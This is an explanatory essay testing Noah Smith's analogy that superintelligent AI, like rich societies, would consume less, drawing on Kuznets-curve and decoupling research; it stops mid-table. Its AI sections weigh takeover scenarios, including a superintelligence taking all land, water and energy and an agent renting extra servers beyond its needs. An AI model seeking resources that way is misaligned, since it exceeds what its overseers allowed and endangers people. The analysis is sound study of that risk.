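# Do richer, more capable societies consume less, and would more capable AI?

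## The argument from rich societies to AI, and the terms it uses

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether a country must use more natural resources as it grows richer. Some hold that growth always needs more energy, metal, water and land. Others hold that past a certain income, people spend their extra money mostly on things like medicine, schooling and software, so an economy can keep growing while its use of natural resources levels off or shrinks. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar dispute about whether a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, would keep acquiring resources until people had too little left to live on.

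The American economist Noah Smith connected the two disputes in *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), a post of 15 December on the blog Noahpinion. In it he explains why he is "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. Most of the post is behind a paywall, but the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted the argument in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*.

The excerpt begins with the worry that a superintelligent AI, which could use all the water, energy, land and minerals in the world, would have no reason to leave any for us. Smith answers that an AI able to rewrite its own utility function (the rule that ranks outcomes from worse to better for that AI) "would simply have no use for infinite water, energy, or land". It could give itself a bliss point, a state that nothing further would improve. This would violate local nonsatiation, the economist's assumption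 that, whatever bundle of goods someone has, there is always a slightly different one they would prefer. Smith adds that humanity is already heading in this direction, even without an AI's power over its own desires. As societies have grown richer, their consumption of goods has levelled off, their spending has shifted towards services, and they have put less strain on natural resources.

The same excerpt makes two proposals. The first is to let fairly smart AI modify its own utility function and so turn itself into a "harmless stoner". The second is to speed up the development of outer space, which suits robots and computers better than it suits people, so that humans and AI compete less for scarce resources on Earth. The second proposal looks like insurance in case AI doesn't reach its bliss point, since an AI that had reached it would hardly need the extra room.

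Smith has become more worried about AI since then, though for other reasons. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, February 2026), he named engineered viruses as his top fear. He kept the analogy with societies: "Smarter humans and richer human societies both tend to be more peaceful", and he "sort of" expects the same from smarter AI. Peacefulness is a different trait from low consumption, since a peaceful country can still burn a lot of oil.

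### The argument in four steps

Smith does not number his premises. Written out, the inference from societies to machines goes like this:

1. Rich societies consume less of nature.
2. Their wealth, or the capability that comes with it, is the cause.
3. The same cause is present in AI systems.
4. So more capable AI systems would take less.

Step 1 is ambiguous because it leaves out what rich societies are being compared with. If the comparison is with poor countries, the premise is false. Rich countries use six times more resources than low-income ones, according to *Global Resources Outlook 2024* by the International Resource Panel, the United Nations' expert body on the subject. The charitable reading compares a rich country with its own past. Smith defended that version in an earlier Noahpinion post, *People are realizing that degrowth is bad*, citing American use of fresh water and various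 metals, and the country's carbon emissions adjusted for trade. He drew on Andrew McAfee's 2019 book *More from Less*. The economist Timothée Parrique, replying to a different post of Smith's, denies that growth in rich countries deserves to be called green, and says the cuts so far are nowhere near as large, consistent or lasting as sustainability would require. Long national records that include imports could settle this.

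Even on the charitable reading, "levelled off" is a weaker claim than "less", because consumption can stop rising at any level. A machine that stopped acquiring resources only after it had taken the whole planet would also have a bliss point, so having one is not reassuring by itself.

Step 2 requires wealth to cause lower consumption, but the two could occur together for other reasons. In Cato Unbound's *Degrowth, Not Efficiency, Is What Matters* (2021), Giorgos Kallis, a defender of degrowth (the view that rich economies should deliberately shrink their use of materials and energy), suggests one possible reason, which is that manufacturing moved abroad. Kallis also argues that economies reinvest their efficiency gains in more output, so resource use rises unless the law limits it. Slower growth is another possible reason. American emissions rose until 2005 and then fell, and Energi og Klima's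 *Can we decouple out of the climate crisis?* attributes the peak more to a weaker economy than to any new decoupling of emissions from output. If that is right, emissions began to fall because the country was getting richer more slowly, which is close to the opposite of what step 2 needs.

Politics is another possible explanation for the fall in consumption, and Smith's own writings supply the evidence. In the Noahpinion post on degrowth, he rejects outsourcing as the main explanation because the trade-adjusted figures fell as well. But he also calls the world's present use of resources unsustainable, says that green growth "won't happen fast enough on its own", and wants governments to force it. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he said that early industrial societies cut down their forests and poisoned their rivers, and that environmental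 movements grew over time in response. In this account, citizens notice damage to the place where they live and press for laws. Wealth may well have helped them do it. One could test how much it helped by comparing countries with similar incomes but different laws, and by checking whether consumption also fell where no law restricted it.

Step 2 also substitutes capability for wealth, but an AI system might be very capable and own nothing. Rich societies have both, so their history can't easily separate the effects of the two.

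Step 3 is the least supported step in the argument. Checking it would mean asking whether each cause of restraint in human societies, such as a full stomach, a price or a law, has a counterpart in an AI system. The Marginal Revolution excerpt names a mechanism for AI, the rewriting of desires, but says that humans lack it. Something else must therefore have levelled off the consumption of goods in rich countries, so the human record can't serve as a test of the AI mechanism, even if both lead to the same result.

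When each person in a country uses less, total consumption falls only if population growth doesn't outweigh the saving. Software can be copied, and Smith told Shapira that he expects "a whole bunch" of godlike AIs rather than just one, so their total consumption could be large even if each consumed modestly.

History also contains a case in which the more capable society took more. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the pessimistic side of the AI dispute, notes that Europeans who reached a new continent did not settle for trading peacefully with the Native Americans and leaving them their land. In the Noahpinion post of February 2026, Smith uses the same case as the direct analogy for an AI that controlled its own mines, chip factories and robots, though he thinks an AI that advanced would see that peaceful coexistence is the better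 long-term strategy. The conclusion one draws about AI therefore depends heavily on which episode in the history of rich societies one generalises from.

Researchers can partly test the conclusion without any analogy by measuring what AI systems use and seek as they become more capable. But present systems are still some way from the one Smith has in mind, and a trend among them might not continue.

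### Per dollar, per person and in total

A good part of the quarrel over step 1 is about what to divide by. Take an invented country over twenty years:

| | Start | Twenty years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
| GDP | $400 billion | $720 billion | +80% |
| Materials used | 200 million tonnes | 216 million tonnes | +8% |
| Materials per dollar of GDP | 0.5 kg | 0.3 kg | −40% |
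| Materials per person | 20 tonnes | 18 tonnes | −10% |
| CO2 emitted inside the country | 100 million tonnes | 80 million tonnes | −20% |
| CO2 from making what the country consumes | 100 million tonnes | 115 million tonnes | +15% |

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Optimists and pessimists can both cite true figures about this country, which uses 40 per cent less material for each dollar of GDP than it used to, but more material in total than ever. Total use equals population times GDP per person times materials per dollar of GDP. Here those three factors were multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.6, so total use rose by 8 per cent.

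Economists call the gap between the two growth rates decoupling. *Indicators to Measure Decoupling of Environmental Pressure from Economic Growth*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the standard definitions. Decoupling occurs when an environmental pressure grows more slowly than the economic activity driving it. It is relative if the pressure still grows, and absolute if the pressure holds steady or falls while the economy grows. The country in the table shows relative decoupling of materials from GDP. To reach absolute decoupling, it has to cut materials per dollar by enough to offset GDP growth. If GDP grows by a fraction *g*, the break-even cut is *g*/(1 + *g*). With growth of 80 per cent, that is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent, so the country's cut of 40 per cent is slightly too small.

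The word "dematerialisation" obscures this difference. Cato Unbound's *How Dematerialization Is Changing the World* (2021), a reply to Kallis, defines it as declining consumption of material and energy per unit of GDP. By that definition, the invented country has dematerialised substantially, even though it uses 16 million more tonnes a year. Smith's claim that people place "less and less of a burden" on natural resources requires a fall in total use, or at least in use per person.

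The last two rows of the table concern trade. Territorial accounts count emissions where they occur, and governments use them to report emissions and set targets. Consumption-based accounts add the emissions from making a country's imports and subtract those from making its exports. Suppose the emissions from making the invented country's imports and exports were equal at the start. By the end, foreign factories emit 45 million tonnes making its imports, and its own factories emit 10 million making its exports. Its consumption-based emissions are then 80 + 45 − 10 = 115 million tonnes. Its territorial emissions have fallen by a fifth, from 100 million tonnes to 80 million, while its consumption-based emissions have risen from 100 million to 115 million. Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* recommends this comparison as the test for offshoring. A country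 has moved emissions elsewhere if its territorial emissions fall while its consumption-based emissions rise. Many real countries have grown much richer while their consumption-based emissions fell. For those countries, this answers Kallis's point about manufacturing as it applies to carbon dioxide, but not as it applies to metals, timber or land, which need accounts of their own.

Carbon dioxide raises another difficulty because it is a pollutant, and a society can pollute less without consuming less. GreenFacts' *Stylized representation of resource decoupling and impact decoupling*, which reproduces a diagram from a 2011 United Nations report, separates resource decoupling (fewer resources per unit of output) from impact decoupling (less harm to the environment). A filter on a power station's chimney, for example, can reduce pollution without reducing the amount of coal burned. In an OECD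 example, emissions of sulphur oxides, the gases behind much acid rain, fell in its member countries between 1980 and 1998 while GDP grew. This was partly because energy use grew much more slowly than output and partly because policy made the energy sector emit less per unit of energy produced.

The fear about AI is that a superintelligence would take the land, water and energy that people need. Cleaner air in rich countries is weak evidence about whether people there have stopped wanting more of those things.

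Consumption is also hard to total. Critics of green growth often add it up by weight, and Smith objects in the Noahpinion post on degrowth that this treats unlike things alike. Someone who uses a tonne of copper still has it afterwards, unlike someone who uses a tonne of oil. Replacing one tonne of oil with two tonnes of sand would count as doubling consumption, even though sand is far more plentiful. The objection is fair, but it also limits what his own side can claim from falling tonnages. For AI, the concern is whether it competes with people for the same scarce resources, and weight is a poor measure of that.

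### What "using less" could mean for an AI system

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Training is the computation that builds the model, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. Every token takes some computing and therefore some electricity. *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) describes an AI agent as a program that applies AI repeatedly until a task is complete. For example, an agent that writes software drafts some code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and each round uses more inference.

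"More capable AI takes less" can then be a claim about a task, about the sector or about an agent.

The claim about a task is that a better system uses less energy or computing to do the same job. This is the counterpart of materials per dollar, and it is mainly a matter of engineering. Even here, the choice of unit matters. A new model may use half the energy per token but produce ten times as many tokens to finish a task, so the task uses five times as much energy as before.

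The claim about the sector is that all the data centres together use less energy. Whether they do depends on how much work people give them. Suppose the energy for a task falls from one watt-hour to a quarter of one, while the number of tasks rises from one billion a day to ten billion. The sector's daily use then rises from 1 gigawatt-hour to 2.5, even though each task is more efficient. The reverse is also possible, since a limit on electricity supply could hold the sector's total flat while individual tasks used more energy.

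The claim about an agent is that the system itself would not try to get more than some limited amount, even if it could. Neither of the other quantities shows whether this is true. Suppose a model answers questions and never tries to acquire anything. If customers like it, its owner may still build a hundred more data centres to run it, and the sector's consumption would rise sharply. Another agent might use very little electricity but keep trying to rent extra servers because more computing would help with its assignment, and fail only because it has no credit card.

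Smith's argument is about agents, and his bliss point concerns what an AI would want for itself. He also expects the sector to grow enormously, writing that AI's abilities scale with the computing applied to them and that each coming year will bring far more computing than the last. These views are consistent because companies and their customers decide how much computing to build.

The evidence from rich societies comes from national accounts, which record what people used given the prices and laws they faced, not what they would have taken if everything had been free and no one could have stopped them. A superintelligence able to take all the world's water, energy and land would be more or less free of those limits.

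## The environmental Kuznets curve

The environmental Kuznets curve (EKC) is the hypothesis that environmental damage per person rises with income in poor countries, peaks at a middle income, and then falls as people grow richer. If consumption of energy, land and water followed the same pattern, it would strongly support the first two steps of Smith's argument. But economists have mostly tested the hypothesis on pollution, and after thirty-five years they still disagree about which pollutants follow the curve and why.

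### From inequality to pollution

The name comes from the American economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed in 1955 that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. *Beyond Income* (Yenihan, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasoning. A modern, productive sector first makes a small group well off, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. As more workers move into that sector, the higher incomes spread and the gap narrows.

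The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found a similar shape in air pollution in 1991. They were studying the proposed North American Free Trade Agreement, which environmentalists opposed because they expected the resulting growth to damage Mexico's environment. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern 2015) recounts that Grossman and Krueger replied with air measurements from cities around the world. Fine smoke and sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal and oil, both peaked at an income of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person. That was roughly Mexico's income at the time, so growth looked likely to make Mexican air cleaner. Suspended particles seemed to decline as income rose, even at low incomes.

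Grossman and Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994; journal version 1995) covered urban air pollution and extended the work to oxygen levels, faecal contamination and heavy metals in river basins. Most indicators got worse and then better as income rose, and most of the turning points came before income reached $8,000 per person.

By then the idea had spread, mainly through the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1992. The economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote that year that for most countries getting rich was "the best – and probably the only – way to attain a decent environment". But Nemat Shafik's research behind the World Bank's report, which examined ten indicators, had much more mixed results. As incomes rose, fewer people lacked clean water and sanitation, and local air pollutants peaked at incomes of between $3,000 and $4,000 per person. Deforestation showed no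 relation to income. River quality worsened, and municipal waste and carbon dioxide per person kept rising. Of these indicators, waste and carbon dioxide are probably the closest measures of how much people consume.

### The standard equation

Most later studies fit some version of this equation to data on many countries over many years:

ln(*E*/*P*) = country effect + year effect + *b*₁ ln(*Y*/*P*) + *b*₂ [ln(*Y*/*P*)]²

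*E* is emissions, *P* is population, *Y* is GDP and ln is the natural logarithm. The country effect allows for permanent differences, such as a cold climate or plentiful coal. The year effect allows for anything that moves all countries together, such as a jump in the oil price. An error term covers whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The curve can be higher for some countries than for others, but the equation gives all countries with the same income the same response to growth.

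That response is the slope of the curve, *b*₁ + 2*b*₂ ln(*Y*/*P*). Economists call it an elasticity, the percentage change in emissions per person that goes with a 1 per cent rise in income per person. For the curve to be a hill, *b*₁ has to be positive and *b*₂ negative. The turning point is where the elasticity is zero, so ln(*Y*/*P*) = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂) and income per person is exp(−*b*₁/(2*b*₂)).

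Suppose *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = −0.2. Then −*b*₁/(2*b*₂) is 10, so emissions per person peak at an income of exp(10), or about $22,000. At an income of $5,000, the elasticity is about 0.6, so 1 per cent of growth adds 0.6 per cent to emissions per person. At $60,000 it is about −0.4. Emissions can still be high past the peak. At $60,000, a country emits only 18 per cent less per person than it did at the peak, and more than it did at $5,000.

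Turning points are also sensitive to small changes in the coefficients, because the last step in calculating them is an exponential. If *b*₁ stays at 4 and *b*₂ changes from −0.2 to −0.18, the turning point rises to about $67,000. At −0.22 it falls to about $8,900. In a real estimate the errors in the two coefficients partly offset each other, but modest changes in data or method can still change the turning point a lot.

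### Why the curve might bend

The usual explanation combines three effects. The scale effect is that a larger economy pollutes more if nothing else changes. The composition effect comes from a change in what the economy produces, such as less steel and more software. The technique effect comes from producing the same things with less pollution, through better technology, cleaner inputs or equipment that captures the pollutant. Suppose income per person doubles, the new mix of output cuts pollution per dollar by 10 per cent, and cleaner techniques halve what remains. Pollution per person is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 times its old level. Without the technique effect, pollution per person would have risen by 80 per cent.

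Smith relies on the composition effect when he points to spending that shifts from goods to services. Stern reviewed studies that split changes in emissions into effects such as composition and technique, and found that technique mattered most, especially techniques aimed at the particular pollutant. Changes in the mix of output mattered in some countries at some times, but less on average. This weakens the case for reading the curve as evidence that people lose interest in material things, since cleaner techniques can cut emissions without reducing consumption.

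Some theorists include tastes in the explanation. In the simplest models, a typical consumer likes goods and dislikes pollution, and firms can replace pollution with other inputs at some cost. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute other inputs for pollution. Under certain simplifying assumptions, growth lowers pollution only if η is greater than 1/σ. If σ is 0.5, then 1/σ is 2, so growth raises pollution when η is 1.5 and lowers it when η is 2.5.

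Pollution either always rises with growth or always falls if extra goods keep losing value at the same rate and clean substitutes stay equally easy to use. For pollution to rise and then fall, at least one of these must change as people get richer. Extra goods may start to lose their value faster, which is close to Smith's idea of satiation, or clean substitutes may become easier to use, which requires no change in what anyone wants. We can't tell which happened from the shape of the curve. Stern also doubts a premise of most such models, that society already charges polluters the right price for the harm they do.

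According to the paper *The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, the hill-shaped curve may appear wherever a desirable good has an undesirable side effect. People first put up with the side effect to get the good, and later pay to reduce it. Pollution is therefore a doubtful model for an AI that wants energy and land for its projects, because it would have no similar reason to cut back on them.

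Brock and Taylor (2004), in *The Green Solow Model*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't require tastes to change. They start from Robert Solow's standard growth model, in which a country with little capital grows fast, because each new machine adds a lot to output, and then slows down as it accumulates more capital. They add pollution and a steadily improving technology for reducing it, and assume that society always spends the same share of its output on reducing pollution.

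Emissions then grow at roughly the growth rate of output minus the rate at which the technology improves. Suppose the technology cuts emissions per unit of output by 3 per cent a year. Emissions rise by about 4 per cent a year while the economy grows at 7 per cent, and fall by about 1 per cent a year once growth has slowed to 2 per cent. The country's emissions follow a hill-shaped curve, but they peak because growth slowed. This is the general version of Energi og Klima's explanation for the American peak in 2005. If it is right, emissions could rise again in a rich country that returned to fast growth.

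The model predicts that emissions per person will converge across countries. Brock and Taylor later found such convergence across 165 countries between 1960 and 1998, and their equations explained between 14 and 42 per cent of the differences in how fast emissions grew. Stern considers the predictions plausible but the model unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain why the share of output spent on reducing pollution should stay constant, and because poor countries have not reliably grown faster than rich ones, as the model requires. He also cites Radoslaw Stefanski's argument that slower economic growth can't be the main reason emissions growth slowed, because the change in emissions per dollar was larger.

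### Which pollutants follow it

The estimates below all come from Stern's review. The studies use dollars of different years, so small differences between rows mean little, but large differences are informative.

| Pollutant | What the researchers measured | Turning point (income per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Concentration in city air | $4,000–5,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide | National emissions, early study (1994) | $10,391 |
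| Sulphur dioxide | National emissions, OECD countries only | $9,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide | National emissions, 100 countries, 1971–2005 | $101,000 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | Concentration in air, 135 countries, 1990–2010 | $7,018 |
| Carbon dioxide | National emissions, 134 countries, 1971–2010 | $2.6 million |

Pollutant concentrations in the air peak at much lower incomes than emissions do. Early in a country's development, industry and people crowd into a few cities, and later they spread out, so city air can get cleaner while national emissions rise. Grossman and Krueger originally found the curve in concentrations, and Stern thinks it still fits them best.

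The three rows with dates and country counts come from Stern's own research group. The researchers compared how fast income and pollution had grown in each country over several decades, rather than their levels, and allowed for the country's starting position. For a country with average income, 1 percentage point of extra economic growth was associated with about 0.9 points of extra growth in carbon dioxide emissions and nearly as much for sulphur dioxide. For fine particles, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimated turning points are very imprecise. For carbon dioxide, the standard error is $9.2 million, more than three times the estimate. This suggests that carbon dioxide emissions had no turning point at any income a country has reached.

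Unlike carbon dioxide emissions, which showed no clear trend over time apart from the effect of income, sulphur dioxide emissions had a strong tendency to fall whatever happened to income, by about 1 per cent a year in an average country with no growth. In a slow-growing rich country, this fall in sulphur emissions can outweigh the effect of growth, so emissions decline while the country gets richer, whereas in a fast-growing middle-income country the effect of growth is larger and emissions rise. A graph of sulphur emissions against income could therefore rise and then fall even though extra income pushes emissions up everywhere.

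There are good reasons for the two gases to differ. Sulphur dioxide does much of its harm within the region that emits it, so a government that cuts it helps its own citizens. Power stations can also use equipment that removes it from their exhaust. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to people elsewhere. Stern adds that no comparable equipment existed for carbon dioxide, so cuts had to come from using less energy or changing fuels. Li and colleagues' large 2007 statistical review of earlier studies, cited by Yenihan and colleagues, found no robust evidence of a curve for greenhouse gases.

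The curve is weakest for the pollutant hardest to separate from energy use. Rich countries have also tended to replace one pollution problem with another. Stern describes the mix of air pollution shifting from soot to sulphur and nitrogen oxides, and then to carbon dioxide.

### Objections to the statistics

Incomes and emissions both tend to drift in one direction for decades, and two drifting series can look related even when nothing connects them. Statisticians call this a spurious regression. Tom Verbeke and Marc De Clercq generated large numbers of unrelated artificial series and found an apparent environmental Kuznets curve in 40 per cent of cases.

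The standard safeguard is to test for cointegration, that is, whether two drifting series keep returning to a stable relation. Stern and Roger Perman did this for sulphur emissions in 74 countries from 1960 to 1990. They found cointegration in about half of the individual countries, but in many of those the curve fell and then rose, instead of rising and then falling. Martin Wagner later showed that these tests were unsuitable, because they are not designed for an equation that contains the square of a drifting variable.

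The equation also leaves out factors such as fuel supplies, climate, politics and trade. Stern reports tests suggesting that the missing factors are related to income, in which case the income coefficients pick up some of their influence. The results for sulphur show how much this can matter. Data from rich OECD countries alone give a turning point of $9,000, while a wider sample gives more than $100,000. If all countries followed a common curve, leaving out the poorer ones shouldn't move its peak by a factor of ten.

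Some studies report a curve that peaks at incomes far above any in the data. Gregory Chow and Jie Li claimed in 2014 to have conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide, because the coefficient on squared income was negative and highly statistically significant. Stern calculated that their average turning point was an income of $378,000 per person. At the incomes countries actually have, emissions in their equations rise with income, but more and more slowly.

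Another problem is that technology and income both advance over time. The standard equation separates their effects only by assuming that time affects every country equally. Studies that relaxed this assumption, including one by Herman Vollebergh and colleagues and one by Stern, found that emissions of both sulphur and carbon dioxide rose with income across the whole range of incomes.

Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman (2026), in *A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve*, tried to answer these criticisms for carbon dioxide, using data on 15 large economies from 1980 to 2019. A conventional model left strong trends in its errors, a common sign of spurious regression. They then gave each country its own slowly shifting trend to represent changes in technology and fuels, and built the hill-shaped curve from two S-shaped curves, one for growth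 and one for the green transition. In this version, which passed most of their tests, emissions peak at an income of roughly $30,000 in Europe and $44,000 elsewhere.

Amoroso and colleagues' own sensitivity checks show that the hill-shaped curve depends on their penalty for country trends that move too much from year to year. Without the penalty, a country's trend is so flexible that it can absorb almost all of the movement in emissions, and the data can't separate the trend from the hill. The penalty is reasonable, since energy systems usually change gradually. When they fitted the model to the seven emerging economies alone, the peak was at the very top of the range of incomes those countries had reached.

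### Three recent studies of carbon dioxide

The most favourable of the recent large studies is by Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Development, Carbon Emissions and Climate Policies*, a working paper from Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. They fitted the standard equation to 191 countries from 1989 to 2022 and found a turning point at about $25,000 per person. When they estimated each country separately, advanced economies such as France and the United States peaked at about $35,000 to $50,000, and emerging economies at $5,000 to $18,000. The hill shape held when they weighted countries by population, added controls, changed data sources and removed countries one by one. They also found a hill shape across 140 regions of Canada, China, Japan and the United States, with a peak near $40,000.

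Splitting the sample by income makes the result less tidy. The 152 emerging economies show a clear inverted U, but among the 39 advanced ones the curve only partly flattens. If wealth brought emissions down, one would expect the reverse. The year effects may be partly responsible, because if emissions fell in most rich countries at the same time, the equation would attribute the fall to the year instead of to income. None of the checks the paper lists tests for the spurious relations that worry Stern. The data also cover only emissions within each country's borders, so they can't show whether production moved abroad.

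Sorge and Neumann (2020), in *Beyond the inverted U-shape*, reached a different conclusion from 69 countries between 1971 and 2014. They argue that an equation with only income and its square is heavily biased towards finding a hill. Such a curve can bend only once, so it cannot show emissions rising again later. They added income cubed, which allows a second bend, and let the response to income differ between countries. For the whole sample, they found an N shape rather than a hill, with emissions rising, falling and then rising again. They found no hill in any of the three income groups either.

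An N shape would count against Smith's first step, since the fall would be only temporary. But Bettarelli and colleagues also tested a cubic term and found no significant effect. The disagreement could come from the different countries and years in the two studies, or from Bettarelli and colleagues' assumption that all countries respond to income in the same way. The data are also thinnest at the far end of an N, because few countries are that rich.

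Yenihan and colleagues studied 128 countries from 1990 to 2022, using a method that estimates each country separately, allows for worldwide shocks and then averages the results. They found a turning point at $4,628 per person, less than a fifth of the Bruegel figure. Their figure may be lower mainly because their curve shows how emissions change with income when energy use per person stays the same. A country well past that turning point could still emit more every year if it kept using more energy. They estimate that 1 per cent more energy per person goes with about 1 per cent more carbon dioxide.

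When they divided the countries by level of industrialisation, only the 37 least industrialised had a statistically significant hill, peaking at $3,253. The 62 countries in the middle group and the 29 most advanced economies did not. Their tests also found little evidence of cointegration, and they measured income in current dollars, so part of its growth over the period is inflation. I would not put much weight on the exact turning point. The close link between energy and emissions is more reliable, since it appears in all three groups.

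### Does income bend the curve, or does policy?

Bettarelli and colleagues tested this by letting the curve vary with the strictness of a country's climate policy, measured by the price it puts on carbon emissions. Stricter policy made the curve lower and flatter. At the 75th percentile of strictness among countries with such a policy, the relation between income and emissions largely disappeared. Bruegel's *Yes, there is an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes a little further and describes the curve at that level as flat. In a separate sample of 40 countries, carbon taxes and emissions trading had a larger effect than fixed limits on emissions.

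Where policy is strict enough to flatten the curve, growth need not raise emissions, but extra income does not lower them either. A more modest tightening does not flatten the curve. At average income, making policy one standard deviation stricter lowers the elasticity from 1.41 to 1.07, so emissions per person still grow slightly faster than income.

Each country gets a single policy score averaged over the whole period, so the comparison contrasts strict countries with lax ones and doesn't follow a country before and after it changes its laws. A country with plenty of hydropower, for example, can adopt a carbon tax more cheaply and would have had low emissions anyway. The 75th percentile is also a carbon tax of only about $6 a tonne, which would add one to two US cents to a litre of petrol. Prices in later years were often higher, but such a low average suggests that the score partly reflects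 other things these countries have in common.

*Environmental policy stringency and CO2 emissions*, an OECD paper, tracks more than 50 sectors in 30 member countries. A one-unit rise in the OECD's index of policy strictness, about one standard deviation, was associated with 4 per cent lower emissions after two years in a sector with typical dependence on fossil fuels. The gap later grew to 12 per cent. This delayed, growing effect is consistent with firms gradually replacing their equipment in response to new rules.

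Defenders of the income explanation can reply that wealth produces the policy, because richer voters care more about clean air and richer governments can afford inspectors. If so, a study that treats policy and income as competing explanations underestimates the effect of income. This is surely partly right, but wealth is not strictly required. Stern notes that developing countries often adopt cleaner technology soon after rich ones do. By the early 1990s, most rich countries had taken much of the lead out of petrol, but so had many poorer ones. The poorer countries differed more from one another than the rich ones did, which suggests that governments at similar incomes made different choices.

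Europe's earlier peak supports the same conclusion. Amoroso and colleagues link it to shared institutions such as the European Union's emissions trading system, though their model doesn't measure policy itself. They also describe large falls that had little to do with income or environmental policy. France built nuclear power stations, Britain switched from coal to gas, and industry in the former East Germany was restructured after reunification.

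Step 2 of Smith's argument therefore needs rewording. Wealth may make it easier for a society to limit its emissions, but the limits seem to come mostly from laws, prices and changes of fuel. For the comparison to hold, an AI would need some counterpart to these.

### When the average falls and the total rises

Even if a country's emissions do rise and then fall as it grows richer, the world's emissions may not fall. Several early studies put the turning point close to average world income, and the World Bank's 1992 report inferred that further growth would soon reduce the damage. But a few very rich countries raised that average. Most people lived on much less, and for most of them growth still meant rising emissions.

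Suppose the curve from the earlier example, which peaks at an income of $22,000, reaches 10 tonnes per person at its peak, and that a world has ten people, two with an income of $90,000 and eight with $6,000. The average income is $22,800, just past the peak, and together they emit about 70 tonnes. If everyone's income doubles, each rich person's emissions fall from 6.7 tonnes to 4.1, but each poor person's rise from 7.1 to 9.3, so the total rises to about 83 tonnes. Stern cites two studies from the 1990s that ran realistic versions of this calculation. Both assumed the curve was correct, and both found that global environmental damage would keep rising for a long time.

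The same problem remains in the more optimistic recent work. Bettarelli and colleagues place China and India on the rising side of the curve. The United States is still the world's second-largest emitter, even though its emissions per person have fallen for two decades.

Carbon dioxide also accumulates, so a country past the peak of the curve still adds to the stock in the atmosphere each year, though more slowly than before. Stern recounts a related objection that the economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues raised in 1995. They argued that advice to grow first and clean up later assumes the damage done before the peak is neither irreversible nor severe enough to stop the growth that is supposed to cure it.

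## Decoupling growth from emissions, energy and materials

The breakdown of material use into population, income per person and materials per dollar works for any environmental impact:

impact = population × income per person × impact per unit of income

Population and income cancel out on the right-hand side, so this identity is true by definition and can't show what causes what. It is still useful for calculating how fast the last factor, which economists call intensity, has to fall to offset growth. Population times income per person is GDP, so if GDP grows by a fraction *g* in a year and intensity falls by a fraction *d*, impact is multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*).

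| GDP growth per year | Fall in intensity per year | Change in impact per year | Change in impact after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | +0.5% | +10% |
| 2% | 5% | −3.1% | −47% |
| 1% | 1.5% | −0.5% | −10% |

When the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, decoupling becomes absolute once intensity falls by slightly less than 2 per cent a year. The last row shows the case in Brock and Taylor's model, where impact falls because growth has slowed. A list of countries that grew while cutting emissions can therefore include some whose technology improved no faster than before.

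The world economy is still growing faster than its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar are falling, so total emissions are rising. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that energy-related emissions rose by about 0.4 per cent in 2025, while the world economy grew by about 3.1 per cent. Emissions per dollar therefore fell by about 2.6 per cent, but they would have had to fall by 3 per cent to keep total emissions flat.

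### Countries that cut carbon dioxide while growing

The best-known tally comes from the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly account of the carbon dioxide that people emit and that land and oceans absorb. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of the latest edition by Australia's national science agency, reports that 40 economies grew between 2016 and 2025 while their fossil emissions fell significantly, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 economies produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. From 2019 to 2025 the number is 59, though not all of those falls are statistically significant.

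These are territorial figures, so a country could join the list by closing its steelworks and importing the steel. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British non-profit Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), covers 113 countries with 97 per cent of world GDP. It divides each country's emissions in the final year by those in the first year, does the same for GDP, and compares the two ratios.

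By this method, 43 countries decoupled absolutely between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the decade before the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The 43 account for 46 per cent of world GDP and 36 per cent of emissions. Green describes the data as consumption-based in the organisation's announcement of the findings, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*. More than 20 economies decoupled absolutely throughout the past two decades. Shifting the start and end years changed the share of world emissions in absolutely decoupled countries by only a few percentage points.

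The 92 per cent in Green's title is a much weaker result because it includes countries, such as China and India, that have decoupled only relatively. Together, these countries produce about 53 per cent of the world's emissions, and their emissions are still rising.

Timothée Parrique, who disputes Smith's view of green growth, thinks even the count of absolutely decoupled countries is misleading. His *A response to Corinne Le Quéré* (November 2026) challenges the figure of 59 countries that Le Quéré, a climate scientist, had publicised. He could check 35 of them in Exiobase, a database that traces emissions through international supply chains. Thirty of the 35 import more emissions than they export. In nine, emissions from production fell between 2019 and 2024 while the footprint of what people consumed rose, with increases from 1 per cent in Switzerland to 24 per cent in Luxembourg.

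That correction is fair, but 26 of the 35 countries still had no rise in their footprint. Parrique also cites an earlier study by Klaus Hubacek and colleagues, which found that 32 countries had decoupled in 2015 to 2018 by production accounts, and 23 by consumption accounts. In both comparisons, allowing for trade removes a little over a quarter of the countries, so offshoring explains some of the cases, but only a minority.

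| Count | Period | Accounts | Countries with a growing economy and falling emissions |
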